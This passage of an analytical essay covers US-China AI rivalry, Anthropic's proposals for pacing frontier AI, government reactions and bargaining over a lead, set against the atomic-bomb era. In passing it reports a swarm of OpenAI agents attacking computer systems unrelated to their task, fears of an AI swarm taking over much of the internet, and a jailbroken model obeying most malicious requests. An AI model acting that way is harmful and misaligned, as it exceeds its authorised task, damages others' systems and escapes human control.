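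Anthropic wants the first outcome mainly because it expects the countries that build the best AI to set the rules for everyone. It also fears that AI would free dictators from relying on human enforcers. It expects a lead in AI to produce leads in weapons, biotechnology and chip design. It calls the American lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states, which is the logic of the bargaining model. The paper doesn't say what terms would be acceptable or whether China would have lasting control over anything.

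Anthropic also wants the lead for safety reasons. If Chinese developers are close behind, it expects companies on both sides to rush out products without enough testing, and governments to avoid regulating them. This agrees with the models in which a developer with a large lead gives up little by slowing down. Anthropic also presents Chinese developers as less careful. As of last year, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. One DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic's belief that its rivals are less careful gives it a further motive to stay ahead, the "saviour premium".

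Anthropic estimates the American lead at several months or more but doesn't claim that the United States is about to win. It describes a continuing contest, with no point at which one side has conclusively won. It is optimistic because of the American advantage in chips. The paper cites an analysis that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. With tighter controls, according to another study it cites, the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

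Amodei had already described a possible bargain in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his proposal that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy. Its opponents would eventually do best to "give up competing with democracies" in return for the benefits and safety from attack. The coalition would thus share benefits in exchange for surrender, while keeping its military superiority. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology from 1953 while keeping its weapons.

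Others have been blunter about winning. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement just after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". Within weeks, Wang had also co-written the MAIM proposal for deterrence by sabotage. The magazine Current Affairs criticises Amodei for seeing the world as a struggle between democracies and autocracies, and quotes his view that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily.

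Amodei does worry about concentrated power in his own country. The Decoder reports that in a January 2026 essay, his main concern about autonomous weapons and AI making strategic decisions was that there might be too few "fingers on the button". He would presumably want more people within a democracy to have a say, but that would not give a foreign rival a share of control.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

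By September, Amodei was calling for American companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

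His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees'. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

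The size of the American lead limits how much democracies could slow down by themselves. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains Amodei's reasoning that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects could overtake them. Amodei warned that China might then be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He also proposed measures to hold China back. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), quotes his hope that these would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

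His sequel in November was more specific. Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He rejected a complete pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the waiting period, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay AI able to do all AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months.

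The American lead in early December was 93 days by Raschka's measure. If Chinese developers did not slow down, the waiting period would use up about two thirds of that lead by the first milestone and all of it by the second. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat, though, because they learn from American models. A lead of 12 to 24 months would leave much more room for caution, so Anthropic's support for export controls is consistent with its support for pacing.

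Lifland doubts that the United States could make superintelligence safe within its lead. He thinks this would take many years of slower progress and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

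Critics suspect that the calls for pacing are motivated by money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A rule that slows everyone down would benefit whoever is ahead. But this motive is only an inference, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal even though their companies were behind Anthropic.

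Anthropic's actions so far also leave open whether it would share power. In November it said it would try a 14-day waiting period and delay a large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would push back the two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept it up, while the delayed training run would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. None of these measures gives outsiders a lasting say in what Anthropic builds, except perhaps through the evaluators' reports.

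### What Washington and Beijing said

American officials did not want to slow down. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump wrote that the only guardrails the United States needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Bessent fears that China would carry on during an American pause, so he might accept a pause that China also observed. Trump objects to all outside controls, including those that could slow down both countries.

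The government could also obstruct companies that wanted to slow down together. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) notes that competition law might let the president stop them from coordinating. It also reports that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for tools that would make it possible to pace development deliberately. Those employees have much less influence over the White House than over their own companies.

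China's Foreign Ministry rejected the calls for a slowdown on the same day Trump did. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* quotes its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, calling the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper efforts towards sound global AI governance. In the Global Times, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang accused Amodei of contradicting himself by wanting China's cooperation on pacing while trying to hold back its AI industry. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports a similar warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another way to contain China.

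In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China called for every country to have equal rights to develop and use AI and opposed technological monopolies. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. These positions suit a country in second place, and China might lose interest in them if it took the lead.

Some people who do not speak for the government also distrust American companies. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who feared that a few companies would control the best AI and everyone else would have to make do with weak systems. He wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. He also admitted that he had joined the race because other companies would build the technology without him.

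When Trump and Xi met in September, their governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, and planned further talks. This was much narrower than an agreement on pacing. Before the meeting, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow down AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

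They met again in Shenzhen in November. In a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control. According to Voice of America, Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

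A hotline could help prevent a war that neither side wants, and it requires the frontrunner to give up very little. Neither country gained a veto over the other's research or a guaranteed share of computing power. Before the September meeting, Thorbecke argued that the talks should count as a success if each side learned enough about the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. By that standard the talks made some progress, but they hardly tested whether the United States would share power.

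China's position could also change. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's rejection reflected current politics and might soften if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The frontrunner and the laggard would then be equally eager for each other's restraint.

### What might make China agree

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling China's AI development to reach a deal that is good for both countries.

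Suppose China thinks it has a 25 percent chance of overtaking the United States if both carry on as they are. An agreement that froze the present ranking might cut this to 5 percent, so China would refuse. A mutual agreement to slow down might leave it with 20 percent, which is slightly worse than no agreement. But if the United States could and would cut China's chance to 5 percent by throttling it unless it agreed to slow down, China would be much better off with the mutual agreement.

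The frontrunner would need a reason to offer such good terms. If the United States could raise its own chance of winning to 95 percent by throttling China, it would lose 15 percentage points by accepting a deal that left it with 80. The deal would be worthwhile if racing carried more than about a 16 percent chance of catastrophe and the deal removed that danger. Without a fear of misaligned AI or of conflict, the United States would do better to throttle China and offer nothing.

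The threat would only work if China could avoid throttling by agreeing. Amodei, however, wants to keep the export controls whatever China does, which may secure the American lead but gives China no reason to slow down. To use controls as leverage, a government would have to be willing to relax at least some of them, and China would have to trust it to do so.

A threat could also encourage the laggard to work harder. The Soviet Union responded to the American monopoly by building a bomb as fast as it could, and China could respond to tighter controls by spending more on its own chip industry. Anthropic sees little evidence that this industry will soon challenge American and allied leadership. If that is right, China has a strong reason to bargain, but the United States has more reason to think it can win without bargaining.

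### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The charter also committed OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power".

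OpenAI's promise to stop competing applies only if another developer is ahead, so it doesn't constrain OpenAI as the frontrunner. Keeping the promise could still make the race safer, since the leader would have one fewer rival and less reason to rush. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the leader was close enough to success, careful enough and similar enough in its values. It was still competing hard with Anthropic in late 2026. Even if OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise, it could easily use those conditions to avoid acting on it.

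A slowdown is similarly easy to support if it depends on everyone else slowing down too. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. An analysis from Fudan University concludes that such a pause would have to include both the United States and China. These conditions make sense because a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. They also let Anthropic support a pause without giving anything up until its rivals do.

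### How far the atomic case applies to AI

Nobody has a decisive lead in AI yet. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, while in 2026 Chinese developers had models that matched what the best American ones could do a few months before. The behaviour of American leaders in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do with a decisive lead. They might become less willing to share as their lead grew, or more willing because they felt less threatened.

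The atomic frontrunner was a government with full control over its bombs, whereas the AI frontrunners are companies whose government disagrees with some of them about what to do. Amodei cannot offer China a treaty, and Trump cannot easily tell how much the country would lose from a slowdown without relying on the companies. An agreement between governments would have to bind both countries' companies, and each company would have an incentive to cheat.

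It may be harder to tell when a country has a dominant AI system than when it has an atomic bomb. An atomic test shows that a country can build a bomb, and enrichment plants are large and hard to hide. AI improves in small steps, and developers can keep their best models secret. But AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips, most of them from a few suppliers, so a modern version of the international authority proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal report would have something physical to own or inspect.

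AI could take longer than the atomic bomb to affect the balance of power. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, points out that electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly by improving communication, transport and logistics rather than by producing dramatic new weapons. It accepts that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, American leaders have time to negotiate, but their lead is also worth less than they think.

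China already has nuclear weapons, so it could do far more damage to the United States than the Soviet Union could in 1946. That gives the present frontrunner a stronger reason to avoid a war, but not necessarily a reason to share control of AI.

The fear of misaligned AI has no real equivalent in the atomic case. Truman could worry that another country would use atomic bombs against the United States, but not that his own bombs would choose their targets. Concern about losing control of AI recurs in the statements of 2026 and is the main reason Amodei gives for slowing down. So far it has led Anthropic to accept some limits on its own speed, but no AI leader has offered a rival country a veto like the one Stimson was willing to give Stalin.
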